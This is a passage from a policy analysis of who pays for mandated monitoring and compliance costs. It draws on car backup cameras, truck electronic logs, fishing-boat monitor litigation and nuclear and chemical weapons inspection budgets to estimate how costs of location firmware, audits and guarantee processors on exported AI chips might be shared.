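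That estimate is 14 to 20 per cent lower than the range in the 2014 rule, which was $154 to $166 in 2019 dollars. It matches the bottom of the range as published only because the rule used 2010 dollars. Both estimates start from the same dismantled cameras, so the later one is not an independent check. NHTSA does not seem to have taken apart a newer system to see whether the predicted savings occurred.

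### Why forecasts often come out too high

Before the rule, the car industry predicted that cameras would cost $2.7 billion a year, or $160 to $200 a vehicle, and that manufacturers would pass the cost on to consumers, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet. The regulator's early estimate was $2.36 billion, compared with no more than $924 million in the final rule, according to *Regulation Review* from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

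Most of that fall came about because NHTSA stopped counting vehicles that it expected to have cameras anyway. Cheaper cameras explain only a little of it, since equipping all 16 million new vehicles a year at the final prices would have cost $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion. Buyers of the vehicles NHTSA stopped counting still paid for a camera, but as a feature they wanted. When it announced the rule, the U.S. Department of Transportation said that many companies were already fitting cameras because of consumer demand.

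A later government estimate attributes far more of the cost to the rule. Simons treats cameras as voluntary only up to the share of vehicles that had one in the 2011 model year, just before the formal proposal could influence designs. On that basis, the rule accounts for $108.92 of the $122.52 that cameras added to the average 2019 car, or 89 per cent. The 2014 analysis attributed cameras in only 27 per cent of vehicles to the rule. Anyone estimating the cost of a chip mandate will also have to decide how much adoption to attribute to it, since Nvidia introduced its own location software, at first as a voluntary tool, while Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act.

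Estimates of a rule's benefits can also fall before the rule is final. The 2010 proposal estimated that cameras in every vehicle would prevent 95 to 112 deaths a year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Rearview Mirrors; Notice of proposed rulemaking* (2013). The final rule lowered the estimate to between 58 and 69, based on better data on accidents and on how drivers use cameras.

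*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later costs for more than two dozen rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, and found that regulators overestimated total cost much more often than they underestimated it. Costs were lower than forecast partly because of new technology and partly because some rules covered fewer sources of pollution, or reduced pollution less, than regulators had expected.

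In some exceptions, such as the Huawei replacement programme, approved costs far exceeded the first estimate. Carriers in that programme were applying for refunds, whereas a car maker that expects to pay for a mandate has reason to predict a high cost.

If the cost of governance hardware fell at the average rate for car parts, a $500 guarantee processor would cost about $348 after production had doubled five times. Car makers could keep fitting much the same camera, but designers replace their AI chips every year or two. If a new generation of chips needed a redesigned processor, some of the savings would be lost.

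### What price indexes show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the main American price indexes, normally treats new safety equipment, such as an airbag, as an improvement in the car rather than a price increase. It gets the cost of the change from the manufacturer and subtracts the value of the change from the rise in the car's price. That value covers development, parts and assembly, plus the manufacturer's established mark-up and, in the consumer index, the retailer's margin.

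The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats pollution controls differently. It counts the added cost of mandated controls as a price rise in the consumer price index, but still adjusts for them in the producer price index, which tracks what manufacturers receive. The bureau's paper *The Treatment of Mandated Pollution Control Measures in the CPI* defends the consumer rule with an imaginary law requiring tyres that do less damage to roads. The buyer pays for the tyres but everyone benefits from the better roads, so the extra cost resembles a tax. If the tyres also lasted longer, the bureau would subtract the value of the longer life from the price rise, because the buyer would receive that benefit.

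By the same reasoning, a chip feature that only helps enforce export controls would count as a price increase, while one that gives early warning of failing parts would count as an improvement.

Suppose a required part is the only change to a car and the bureau values it at $150. The table shows what would enter the consumer index.

| Rise in the car's price | Price change recorded, safety part | Price change recorded, pollution control |
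|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$150 | $0 |
| $75 | −$75 | $75 |
| $150 | $0 | $150 |
| $200 | $50 | $200 |

In this simple case, an economist could work out how much of the cost the buyer paid, but on a real car dozens of things change at once, and the indexes don't separate the price of one part from the rest.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) valued the improvements in 2001 light trucks at $298.62, including $9.42 for mandated safety equipment and $90.78 for changes under the Clean Air Act. The total was 66.3 per cent of the rise in list prices, which was about $450. These figures do not show how much of the cost buyers paid, because the bureau calculated the $298.62 from manufacturers' costs and mark-ups. It would have been the same if manufacturers had given the equipment away and raised prices for some other reason.

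The figures are more useful as a check on cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics valued a newly required release handle inside the boot of 2001 cars at $1.92, or about $2.70 in 2019 dollars. Simons, using NHTSA's methods, puts the handle at $1.82 in a 2019 car. The estimates are close enough to suggest that manufacturers did not greatly inflate the cost they reported, at least for one very cheap part. Later breakdowns are less useful. For 2007 light trucks, the Bureau gives only a combined figure of $160.09 for mandated and voluntary safety equipment.

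Some models gained cameras during the camera rule's phase-in, while similar models already had them. An economist could have measured pass-through directly by comparing how the two groups' selling prices changed, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### Electronic logs: the monitored party buys the monitor

American truck drivers may normally drive for no more than 11 hours between long rests. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress ordered a switch to electronic logging devices, which most drivers who must keep logs have needed since December 2017. The device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. The trucking company, or the driver who owns the truck, has to buy it.

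The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, estimated in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) that a logging device would cost roughly $165 to $832 per truck per year, including any subscription. Competition soon produced cheaper devices. Around the time the rule took effect, Garmin sold one for about $250 with no subscription, or about $62 a year over four years.

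| Official yearly estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Devices | about $1.03 billion |
| Obeying the limits on hours more closely | about $0.79 billion |
| Total cost, including small items | about $1.84 billion |
| Less paperwork | about $2.44 billion |
| Fewer crashes | about $0.57 billion |
| Total benefit | about $3.01 billion |

The saved paperwork was worth more than twice the cost of the devices, and many large fleets bought them before the order. Other companies bought them only when they had to. Smaller companies may have saved less than the agency assumed, partly because drivers are often paid by the mile and a company gains little from shortening their unpaid time. Paper logs also gave drivers some freedom to exceed the limit on driving hours.

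That freedom could be worth far more than the cost of the device. In an illustrative case, a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at $2 a mile earns $200,000. A $500 device costs half a cent a mile over that distance. If keeping honest records cut the truck's mileage by 5 per cent, the owner would lose $10,000 in revenue, less the fuel and other costs saved. A trucker might therefore accept the price of the device and still oppose the rule.

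The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small operators, challenged the rule requiring electronic logging devices in court and lost in 2016. Most American trucking companies have ten trucks or fewer. Subscriptions cost roughly the same per truck for any fleet, so the devices did not disadvantage small companies as severely as a one-off design cost can. Losing their advantage over rivals that already kept electronic records probably hurt them more.

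Buyers of monitoring devices also bear the risk that a device will not qualify. Manufacturers certify their own products, and the agency has since removed many from its approved list. Truckers who had bought a removed device then had to replace it.

The evidence on safety falls short of the official estimate that the rule would save 26 lives a year. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small carriers with large ones, many of which had installed devices earlier, before and after the deadline. Small carriers broke the limits on hours much less often after the deadline, but their crashes did not fall, and inspectors caught more of their drivers speeding or driving unsafely. Drivers probably hurried to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

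Freight rates don't clearly show who finally paid. Rates for trucks hired at short notice were high in the winter of 2017–18, when the rule took effect, and some of the increase may have come from drivers working fewer hours. But the economy was also strong and trucks were scarce. Rates fell in 2019 even though the devices were still compulsory. The device costs half a cent a mile, which is too little to detect among swings that large.

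### Studies that measured pass-through

*The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020) examines a much larger cost increase. In February 2018 the United States put a tariff on washing machines from almost every country. The rate was 20 per cent until imports passed a yearly quota, then 50 per cent. The economists compared the retail prices of washing machines with those of other household appliances, which show how washing machine prices would probably have changed without the tariff.

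Washing machine prices rose by nearly 12 per cent, or about $86 each. Tumble dryer prices rose by about $92, although the tariff didn't apply to dryers. Americans usually buy the two machines as a pair and sellers often price them alike, so they could spread the increase over both. American brands also raised their prices, since their foreign competitors had become more expensive. Counting dryers and American brands, prices rose by more than the tariff would explain. Consumers paid about $1.5 billion more a year, while the tariff brought the Treasury about $82 million.

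An economist who looked only at washing machines would have missed around half of what buyers paid. An economist who looked only at AI chips could make the same mistake, because Nvidia also sells network equipment and complete systems and could recover the cost of a chip feature by charging more for those.

Unlike tariffs, most costs do not protect producers from foreign rivals. *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020) studied makers of six fairly uniform products, including cement, bread and plywood, using census data on individual factories from the 1970s to the 1990s. Regions generated electricity from different fuels, so a national rise in the price of coal or gas raised factories' costs more in some places than in others. On average, producers passed on about 70 per cent of the change in their costs to buyers and absorbed the rest.

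The closest evidence for cars comes from discounts. *$1,000 Cash Back* (Busse, Silva-Risso and Zettelmeyer, 2006) compared prices at Californian dealers just before and just after a promotion began or ended. Customers kept 70 to 90 per cent of a rebate the manufacturer paid to them, but got only 30 to 40 per cent of a discount it paid to dealers, who did not have to mention it.

Who received a payment or got the bill mattered here, unlike in the simple theory set out earlier, because buyers and dealers haggled and buyers did not always know what the dealer had received. Chip prices are also negotiated privately. A cloud provider that knows built-in circuits cost $31 a chip can more easily refuse a $100 surcharge than one that has to guess.

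Prices can also behave differently at each stage of a supply chain. *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath, Neiman and Tang, 2021) combines official records of import prices with prices from large retailers to study the broader American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. American importers paid nearly the whole tariff, because foreign suppliers barely cut their prices. Shop prices rose much less, so retailers seem to have accepted lower margins. Server makers and cloud providers similarly stand between Nvidia and AI developers, and could absorb part of a cost increase that Nvidia passed on in full.

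### Why a tariff is an imperfect guide

A tariff depends on where a product comes from, so a manufacturer can sometimes avoid it by moving production. Washing-machine makers did this after earlier American duties aimed at particular countries, and prices then rose much less than they did in 2018. Moving production would not exempt a chip designer from a rule that applied to the chip regardless of where it was made.

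A tariff can also let domestic producers, who don't pay it, raise their prices. A design rule that covers every producer gives none of them that protection, although a company that can comply unusually cheaply may benefit.

The costs also differ in size and kind. Tariffs of 20 to 50 per cent are large enough to change prices visibly, and importers pay them on each machine. Location firmware would add about $51 to the cost of a $25,000 chip, or 0.2 per cent, and much of that is a fixed cost, which gives the designer little reason to change its price. The guarantee processor would add $600, or 2.4 per cent. An outsider would struggle to detect price changes that small in private contracts.

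Unlike a tariff, a required feature also changes the product. This can make the product worth more to buyers, as cameras did for many drivers, or less, if the feature slows a chip down.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI chips

The camera rule covered every manufacturer selling in the United States. A chip rule could likewise cover every American designer, so Nvidia and AMD could each pass on the cost with little fear of being undercut by the other. But the Chip Security Act would not bind a Chinese designer such as Huawei selling to a data centre in Malaysia. American designers should therefore be able to pass on more of the cost to customers who can't or won't buy Chinese chips.

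AI developers have fewer substitutes than the number of chip companies suggests. Many have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would need time and engineers to move it, so they are likely to accept a small price rise this year. Over several years they could switch. Drivers are in a similar position, since they can put off buying a car but can't change the one they have.

Scarce supply, however, tends to lower pass-through. Factories in the energy study could cut production when their costs rose, which helped to push prices up. During a shortage, Nvidia would still sell every chip it could get, so its pass-through might be close to zero unless customers were already queueing at its current price.

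The largest buyers of AI chips have more bargaining power than any car buyer. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips and can threaten to use more of them. If Nvidia added $31 to the price of each chip, a company buying 500,000 a year would pay an extra $15.5 million a year, too little to justify a new design. At $600 a chip, it would pay an extra $300 million a year, enough to affect how many chips it buys and how many it designs itself.

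A company that designed its own chips would still have to pay for the feature if the rule covered chips made for in-house use, and it might have fewer chips over which to spread the development cost. It could, however, avoid any mark-up that Nvidia added. Nvidia would therefore find it hard to charge these customers much more than the cost of the feature, while a neocloud with no chip of its own would have less bargaining power.

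## Monitors on fishing boats: whether an agency can make the monitored pay

Car makers buy the cameras that federal rules require, and truckers buy their own electronic logs. Federal law also lets the government put monitors on fishing boats, but in most fisheries it doesn't specify who pays them. Atlantic herring fishermen have been in court over this since 2020. The Chip Security Act would similarly let the Commerce Department choose audits or location checks without specifying who pays for them.

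### The 2020 herring rule

The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 governs fishing in American waters. Regional councils write a plan for each fishery, and the National Marine Fisheries Service turns the plans into regulations. The service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which belongs to the Commerce Department. A plan may require boats to carry observers, who record what the crew catches and what it throws back.

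The government once paid for all the observers that the New England council required on herring boats. The council later wanted more accurate figures on the catch, especially the haddock, river herring and shad caught by accident. NOAA's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2020) set a target of monitoring 50 per cent of trips by boats with either of two main kinds of herring permit. Observers paid by the government count towards the target, so if they covered 10 per cent of trips, monitors paid by the boats' owners would cover another 40 per cent.

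When the service selected a trip, the boat's owner had to hire a monitor from an approved company or give up fishing for herring on that trip. NOAA estimated the cost at $710 a day, or $2,130 for a three-day trip. The Relentless and the Persistence, two boats whose owners sued, freeze their catch at sea and stay out for 10 to 14 days. Monitoring a 12-day trip would cost $8,520, even if the boat caught no herring.

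NOAA estimated that these payments could reduce an owner's annual returns, defined as revenue minus operating costs, by up to about 20 per cent. A boat with $1 million in revenue and $700,000 in operating costs would lose up to about $60,000 of its $300,000 return. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents the fishermen, contends in *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026) that $710 can exceed a boat's profit for the day. Both claims could be true, since a boat would pay on only some of its trips.

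Under the rule, a boat could avoid the fee by getting a waiver if no monitor was available or if it planned to land less than 50 tonnes of herring. Some trawlers could instead use cameras on board and have samplers examine the catch in port.

### How NOAA divided the bill

NOAA had rejected earlier proposals from the council. Some would have committed the agency to spending money that Congress had not yet provided, and others split the costs in ways that federal law did not allow. NOAA concluded that it had to assign each category of cost entirely to itself or the industry, rather than pay a percentage of each monitor's wages.

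| Government pays for | Boats pay for |
|---|---|
| Training facilities and certification | Monitors' wages and travel |
| Selecting trips | Equipment that NOAA doesn't supply, such as cameras |
| Processing the data | The monitoring company's overheads |
| Checking monitors' performance | A monitor's time when a boat fails to sail and hasn't cancelled |

NOAA's principle was that the government must pay any cost whose benefit goes to the government. This is hard to apply consistently because the government also benefits from the catch data that the boats were to pay for.

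The division also made monitoring depend on NOAA's budget. If Congress gave NOAA no money for its share, the programme would not run that year and the boats would sail without the extra monitors.

NOAA began selecting trips for monitoring in July 2021 and then found temporary funding to cover the boats' share of the cost too. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Industry Cost Reimbursement for Atlantic Herring Industry-Funded Monitoring* (2023) reports that it refunded all of what boats had paid for monitors at sea. It also refunded the cost of sampling in port and paid the camera company directly. NOAA suspended the programme on 1 April 2023 because it had no permanent funding for its own administrative costs, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Atlantic Herring Industry-Funded Monitoring Program Suspended Beginning April 2023*. Taxpayers therefore covered the whole cost while the programme ran, although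 the boats were legally responsible for paying their share.

Boats that fish for cod, sole and similar species have had a comparable arrangement. The government made their owners responsible for paying monitors in 2016, but the owners have since been refunded with federal money. By spring 2025 that money had nearly run out, and a meeting summary from NRCC (2025), a body that coordinates fisheries management in the Northeast, records a warning about unpaid invoices. Because the refund depends on yearly funding, boat owners bear the risk that it will stop.

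### The gap in the statute

The Magnuson-Stevens Act makes three groups pay for observers: foreign boats in American waters, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats in the North Pacific, where many of the largest American fishing companies operate. For the last two groups, it caps the fees at 2 or 3 per cent of the value of the catch. It contains no similar terms for Atlantic herring boats.

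The fishermen argue that Congress knew how to make boats pay and chose not to do so here. The caps support their argument, because it would be odd for Congress to limit the fees of some of the country's largest fishing companies and let family businesses be charged a larger share of their revenue. In the example above, the $60,000 charge is 6 per cent of the boat's revenue, twice the highest cap. Cause of Action Institute (2020), which represents some of the fishermen, also argued that the charge broke the laws on how agencies raise money and was "a tax by another name".

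The government considers a monitor's pay an ordinary cost of compliance. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), by the fishermen's lead lawyer, summarizes the government's argument that the power to require monitors includes the power to decide how to fund them. Alternatively, the government relies on a clause that lets plans include other measures "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery.

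### What the Supreme Court decided

Two groups of fishermen sued in 2020, one in Washington and one in Rhode Island, and both lost at first. The courts relied to varying degrees on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In the Washington case, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2022), found the act unclear about who should pay and accepted the government's reading. Judge Walker dissented. He thought Congress had clearly withheld the power by providing for industry fees elsewhere but not for herring.

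The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which also covers *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*. Judges must now work out the best reading of a statute for themselves. They may learn from an agency's view, particularly a long-standing one, but they don't have to adopt it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges decide how far it extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

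The court did not decide who pays for herring monitors. The fishermen had asked it to, but it agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*. It threw out both rulings against them and sent the cases back to the lower courts for a new hearing.

### The rulings since 2024

The only ruling on the question since then went against the fishermen. In *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, decided on 15 July 2025, Judge Smith of the federal court in Rhode Island upheld the rule without deferring to the agency. He began from a "default norm" that the government does not reimburse companies for the cost of obeying valid regulations. He reasoned that because Congress had allowed the agency to require monitors, the agency needed no further permission to make the fishermen pay for them.

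Smith also read the "necessary and appropriate" clause as giving the agency broad discretion. He found more support in a provision that lets the agency punish an owner who fails to make a required payment for observers. That penalty would make little sense if owners never had to pay. The fishermen replied that the provision concerned only foreign boats, but Smith found no such limit in its wording.

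The "default norm" is the part of the ruling with the least legal authority. The phrase comes from one judge's separate opinion in a 2017 case that fishermen lost because they had sued too late. Two of the three judges in that case said clarification from Congress would help, according to The Kansas City Star's *Court ruling favors US government in fishing monitor dispute*. An appeals court repeated the phrase in its 2023 Relentless ruling, which the Supreme Court later threw out.

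Many rules make companies buy equipment, such as cameras in cars and logs in trucks, so the New Civil Liberties Alliance goes too far in denying that any such norm exists. But the herring rule makes companies pay a person to collect data for the government, and practice on paying inspectors is more mixed. Public companies pay their own auditors, for example, while the government pays for ordinary meat inspection. In a brief supporting the fishermen, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) argues that the power to place monitors on a boat does not include the power to make the boat's owner pay their salaries.

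The owners of the Relentless filed their opening appeal brief in January 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) listed the case as pending in August, and the appeals court does not seem to have ruled since. The D.C. Circuit had put the Loper Bright case on hold, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026), and that case was still pending in May.

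NOAA may end the dispute before either court answers the question. In April 2026 the council declined to reconsider the programme and, according to New England Fishery Management Council's *April Meeting Summary* (2026), left its list of planned changes as it was. On 1 May the head of the fisheries service wrote to ask the council to reconsider, saying that the programme had never reached its 50 per cent target and that the service was unlikely to have the money to run it. His letter appears in the same packet of correspondence as Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026).

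The letter warns that the Secretary of Commerce could start withdrawing the rule himself if the council did not act. It describes withdrawal as a step towards resolving both lawsuits, but does not concede that the rule was unlawful. New England Fishery Management Council (2026) put the request on the agenda for its June meeting. If NOAA withdraws the rule, the courts may well dismiss the cases without deciding who pays.

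### Tracking units: a refund for the device, a bill for the signal

The fisheries service divided the cost of satellite tracking differently. Many fishing boats must carry a unit that regularly reports their position, so officials can tell whether a boat has entered a closed area. Through an interstate fisheries commission, the service has refunded owners for the purchase of the unit, for many years up to $3,100. Owners pay for installation and for transmitting the reports.

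Owners could get the refund only if federal rules required the unit on their boat and the service had approved the model. Before applying, they also had to install the unit, activate it and get confirmation that it was reporting. Refunds depended on the funds available. If transmission costs $50 a month, an illustrative figure, then after a little over five years the owner has spent more on transmission than the $3,100 taxpayers spent on the device.

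Paying only for a working unit means the government need not rely on the companies' own word, as it did in the wiretap programme. The same condition would suit chips, since a landmark server could confirm that a chip replies before the government refunds anything. But most of the cost of location firmware comes from running the servers, so a refund for equipment alone would leave the companies paying most of it. Such a refund would cover a larger share of the cost of a retrofitted guarantee processor.

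### Which costs BIS could impose on chip exporters

No court seems to have decided who must pay for monitoring AI chips. A ruling on fishing law would not settle what export law allows, even though BIS and the fisheries service both belong to the Commerce Department. The table is an analysis of how the reasoning in the herring cases might apply to a law that orders audits or location checks without saying who pays for them.

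| Cost | Would BIS need express words from Congress? |
|---|---|
| The exporter's own staff, records and firmware | Almost certainly not |
| A private auditor whom the exporter hires | Probably not, but a challenge is plausible |
| A landmark network run by a designer that isn't the exporter | Possibly |
| The wages of BIS inspectors | Almost certainly |
| A charge based on the chip's price | Almost certainly |

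The exporter's own costs are the easiest for an agency to impose. Even the herring fishermen accepted that the government could make them carry monitors, and objected only to paying for them. Exporters already pay to keep records and screen customers, and installing firmware or filing an inventory would be the same kind of expense.

Private auditors are the closest match to herring monitors. An exporter could borrow the fishermen's argument that the power to order an inspection is separate from the power to bill for it. It could also argue that if an auditor does the work of a BIS inspector and no licence is available without the audit, the auditor's bill resembles one of the licence fees that Congress has barred.

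BIS would have good answers. The money would go to a private company, and the audit would happen after export, whereas the ban covers the handling of an application. Export law also has no equivalent of the three groups that the fisheries act makes pay, so an exporter would lack the fishermen's best argument. And Congress has given Commerce broad power to set conditions on exports.

Another part of the herring rule supports BIS by analogy. Some trawlers may enter certain closed areas only with an observer on board. When the government did not supply one, the rule let owners hire their own, at an estimated $818 a day. Those owners were buying access they would not otherwise have had. An exporter that pays for an audit to reach a restricted market is in much the same position. The argument is weaker if exporters come to need the audit to sell almost anywhere abroad.

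The burden would also be lighter for a chip owner than for the owner of a herring boat. At the prices assumed earlier, private audits would cost a neocloud with 1,000 chips about $100 a chip each year, or roughly half a per cent of the $18,400 in rent each chip earns. A modest charge is easier to defend as "necessary" than one that takes a fifth of an owner's return, although judges don't interpret a statute by the size of the charge alone.

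The landmark network is a harder case because the exporter may be a server maker rather than Nvidia. BIS could require each exported chip to respond to a landmark server and leave the server maker to negotiate with Nvidia. Ordering Nvidia to build a network for chips that other companies export would be a larger step, and Nvidia could reasonably ask where Congress had authorised it.

BIS would probably need an act of Congress to bill exporters for its own inspectors or charge them a percentage of the chip's price, as with the export fees discussed earlier. The herring rule avoided this problem by having boats pay private monitoring companies while NOAA paid its own staff. BIS could split the costs the same way, paying to accredit auditors and choose sites while exporters pay for the visits.

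BIS would also be harder to sue than the fisheries service. The Supreme Court based its *Loper Bright* ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and courts review them. Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law's provisions on judicial review. An exporter would probably have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that another reading of the statute is better. The exemption might not cover duties that Congress creates in a separate act, so the difficulty of suing also depends on the final wording of the Chip Security Act.

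Congress could also decide what happens when the government's share of the funding runs out. Under the herring rule, boats sailed without monitors, so the public lost the data at no cost to the owners. If chips could not be exported without an audit, a shortage of BIS staff to accredit auditors would delay sales instead. Exporters would have a strong reason to lobby for BIS's budget, but they would bear the cost of a delay they could not prevent.

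Congress could settle who pays with one sentence in the statute, and it could cap the charge, as it did for the North Pacific. On a $25,000 chip, a 2 per cent cap would be $500 and a 3 per cent cap would be $750. Either would cover location firmware at $51 a chip, or four years of audits at $400 a chip in the small neocloud above. Only the higher cap would cover the guarantee processor, at an assumed $600.

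## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections: how treaties divide the bill

Governments that sign a treaty have no legislature above them to decide who pays for verification, so they have to agree on how to split the cost and rely on each other to pay. They split the cost of nuclear inspections differently from the cost of chemical weapons inspections, and a treaty on AI could use either method.

### The nuclear rule: each side bears its own expenses

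The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Each country signs an agreement modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

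Under paragraph 15 of the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA and a member country each pay for their own duties, so the agency pays its inspectors and the country pays for its own records and staff. The IAEA reimburses the country for "extraordinary expenses" that result from a specific agency request, but only if it agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors ask for. A country outside the IAEA must reimburse the agency's safeguards expenses in full.

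Agreeing on costs in advance protects the IAEA from surprise claims. If a plant operator asks for an unusually high sum to meet a request, the agency can change the request before anyone has spent the money. The FBI had much less control over the wiretap costs described earlier, because it had to bargain with companies whose equipment it needed.

### How members fill the IAEA's budget

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €172.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the agency's regular budget. This includes €1 million for capital spending. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year, according to Carlson and Tilemann in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (2026). Dividing the verification budget by 3,000 gives about €57,000 per activity, so the $50,000 assumed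 earlier for an audit of a chip site is a plausible order of magnitude, though the IAEA's money also pays for work away from the sites.

The agency divides this budget using the United Nations scale, which is meant to reflect each country's capacity to pay. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which uses the same scale, the minimum rate is 0.001 per cent and the maximum for the least developed countries is 0.01 per cent.

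The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) then adjusts the UN rates. It raises the rate of the largest contributor, the United States, from 22 to 25 per cent, leaves the minimum rate unchanged, and multiplies every other country's rate by about 0.962. The table applies the resulting rates to the safeguards budget, using the rate the UN General Assembly set for Algeria as an example.

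| Country | UN rate | IAEA base rate | Share of €172.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 25% | €43.1 million |
| Algeria | 0.087% | 0.084% | €144,000 |
| A country at the minimum | 0.001% | 0.001% | €1,700 |

Many poorer countries also receive, or once received, a discount on the safeguards part of their bill. The IAEA calls this discount "shielding" and is phasing it out. The last group still receiving it pays 88 per cent of its base rate in 2026, and the discount should disappear in 2032. A country in that group with a base rate of 0.01 per cent saves about €2,100. Thirty-two "unshielded" countries make up the difference.

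Under this scale, a country's share doesn't depend on whether it is inspected. Together, the United States and China owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget, roughly $250 million, although the treaty lets both keep nuclear weapons and doesn't require them to accept the inspections it imposes on others. They pay because they are large economies, and presumably because they value knowing what other countries are doing.

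### Frozen budgets, voluntary money and arrears

IAEA members agreed to hold the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in euros, and the plan for 2027 does the same. The agency's usual method would have added 3.8 per cent a year for inflation. If prices rise at that rate, the 2027 verification budget will buy what about €160 million would have bought in 2025. The EU (2026) accepted the freeze for the sake of consensus but warned that such budgets are real cuts, which the agency cannot sustain without affecting its work.

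Voluntary contributions are supposed to fill part of the gap. The agency puts its total verification needs for 2026 at €223.7 million, of which the regular budget does not cover €51.3 million, or 23 per cent. Its work on nuclear security, which includes protecting material from theft, depends on voluntary contributions for 85 per cent of its needs.

Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. A country can refuse to increase the regular budget and then pay separately for the projects it likes. Inspections also compete for money with the agency's other work, such as cancer treatment. The G-77 (2026), a bloc that represents many developing countries, wants the regular budget to give equal importance to all three of the agency's purposes, including the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology.

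Late payment has become a more urgent problem than the size of the budget. The EU expressed alarm that IAEA members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that it could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China for increasingly paying late, and call the delays bullying.

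The only penalty for paying late is losing voting rights once a member is more than two years in arrears. A large contributor can therefore pay late every year without losing its vote. The IAEA has proposed raising its cash reserve to a twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, which would cover less than a third of the €124.2 million outstanding.

### What plant operators pay

The IAEA's budget leaves out much of the cost of safeguards. The model agreement requires each country to run a national accounting system that measures nuclear material arriving, leaving or being lost, takes physical inventories and reports the results. Inspectors then check these accounts with their own measurements. The agreement also requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work. This keeps the agency's costs down because the national system does most of the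 bookkeeping.

Paragraph 15 doesn't settle how a government and its nuclear companies split the national share of the costs. A government can pay for its own regulator and leave the plant operator to pay for accountants, instruments and escorts for inspectors. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Expenses* extends the IAEA's promise of reimbursement to operators. They can recover extraordinary expenses that the IAEA agreed to in advance, and the cost of extra measurements or samples that an inspector requests, but they pay for ordinary compliance themselves.

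The ordinary cost is probably small for a large power station. If five people on €100,000 a year each kept the nuclear material accounts of a reactor that generated 8 million megawatt-hours a year, their pay would add about 6 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or about 0.1% of a €60 price. A small research reactor might need one or two people for similar work and have no electricity to sell.

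Operators may also have to change the building itself so that inspectors can mount cameras, run cables through thick walls, or get a clear view of fuel as it moves. The IAEA encourages designers to plan for these needs before construction, an approach it calls "safeguards by design", and says this avoids expensive alterations later. Moving a cable on a drawing costs almost nothing, while drilling through a finished wall in a radioactive area may require a shutdown. At €60 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses €1.44 million in sales for each day it stands idle.

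The evidence that planning early saves money is mostly engineering judgement, because measured comparisons are hard to find. Early planning also wastes money if the feature is never required. Suppose a feature costs €1 million to include in the design and €5 million to add afterwards. Including it early pays off only if the chance of needing it is above 20 per cent. The designer of a civilian reactor can usually be sure that inspectors will come, but a chip designer can't be sure that a tamper-resistant case will be needed.

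### The chemical rule: the possessor pays

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a country that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for international verification of their storage and destruction, unless the convention's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V applies the same rules to factories that made the weapons.

Article VIII puts the remaining costs into a common budget, which members share according to the UN scale of assessments. That budget pays for routine inspections of chemical plants, most of which have never had anything to do with weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out both kinds of inspection.

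The convention makes the country responsible for a chemical weapons stockpile pay to destroy it, much as environmental law makes polluters pay for cleanup. This applies even when the weapons are in another country, so Japan has to pay to destroy those its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Under Article IX, if a member abuses its right to demand a surprise inspection of another, the council must consider whether the member that demanded it should pay some of the cost.

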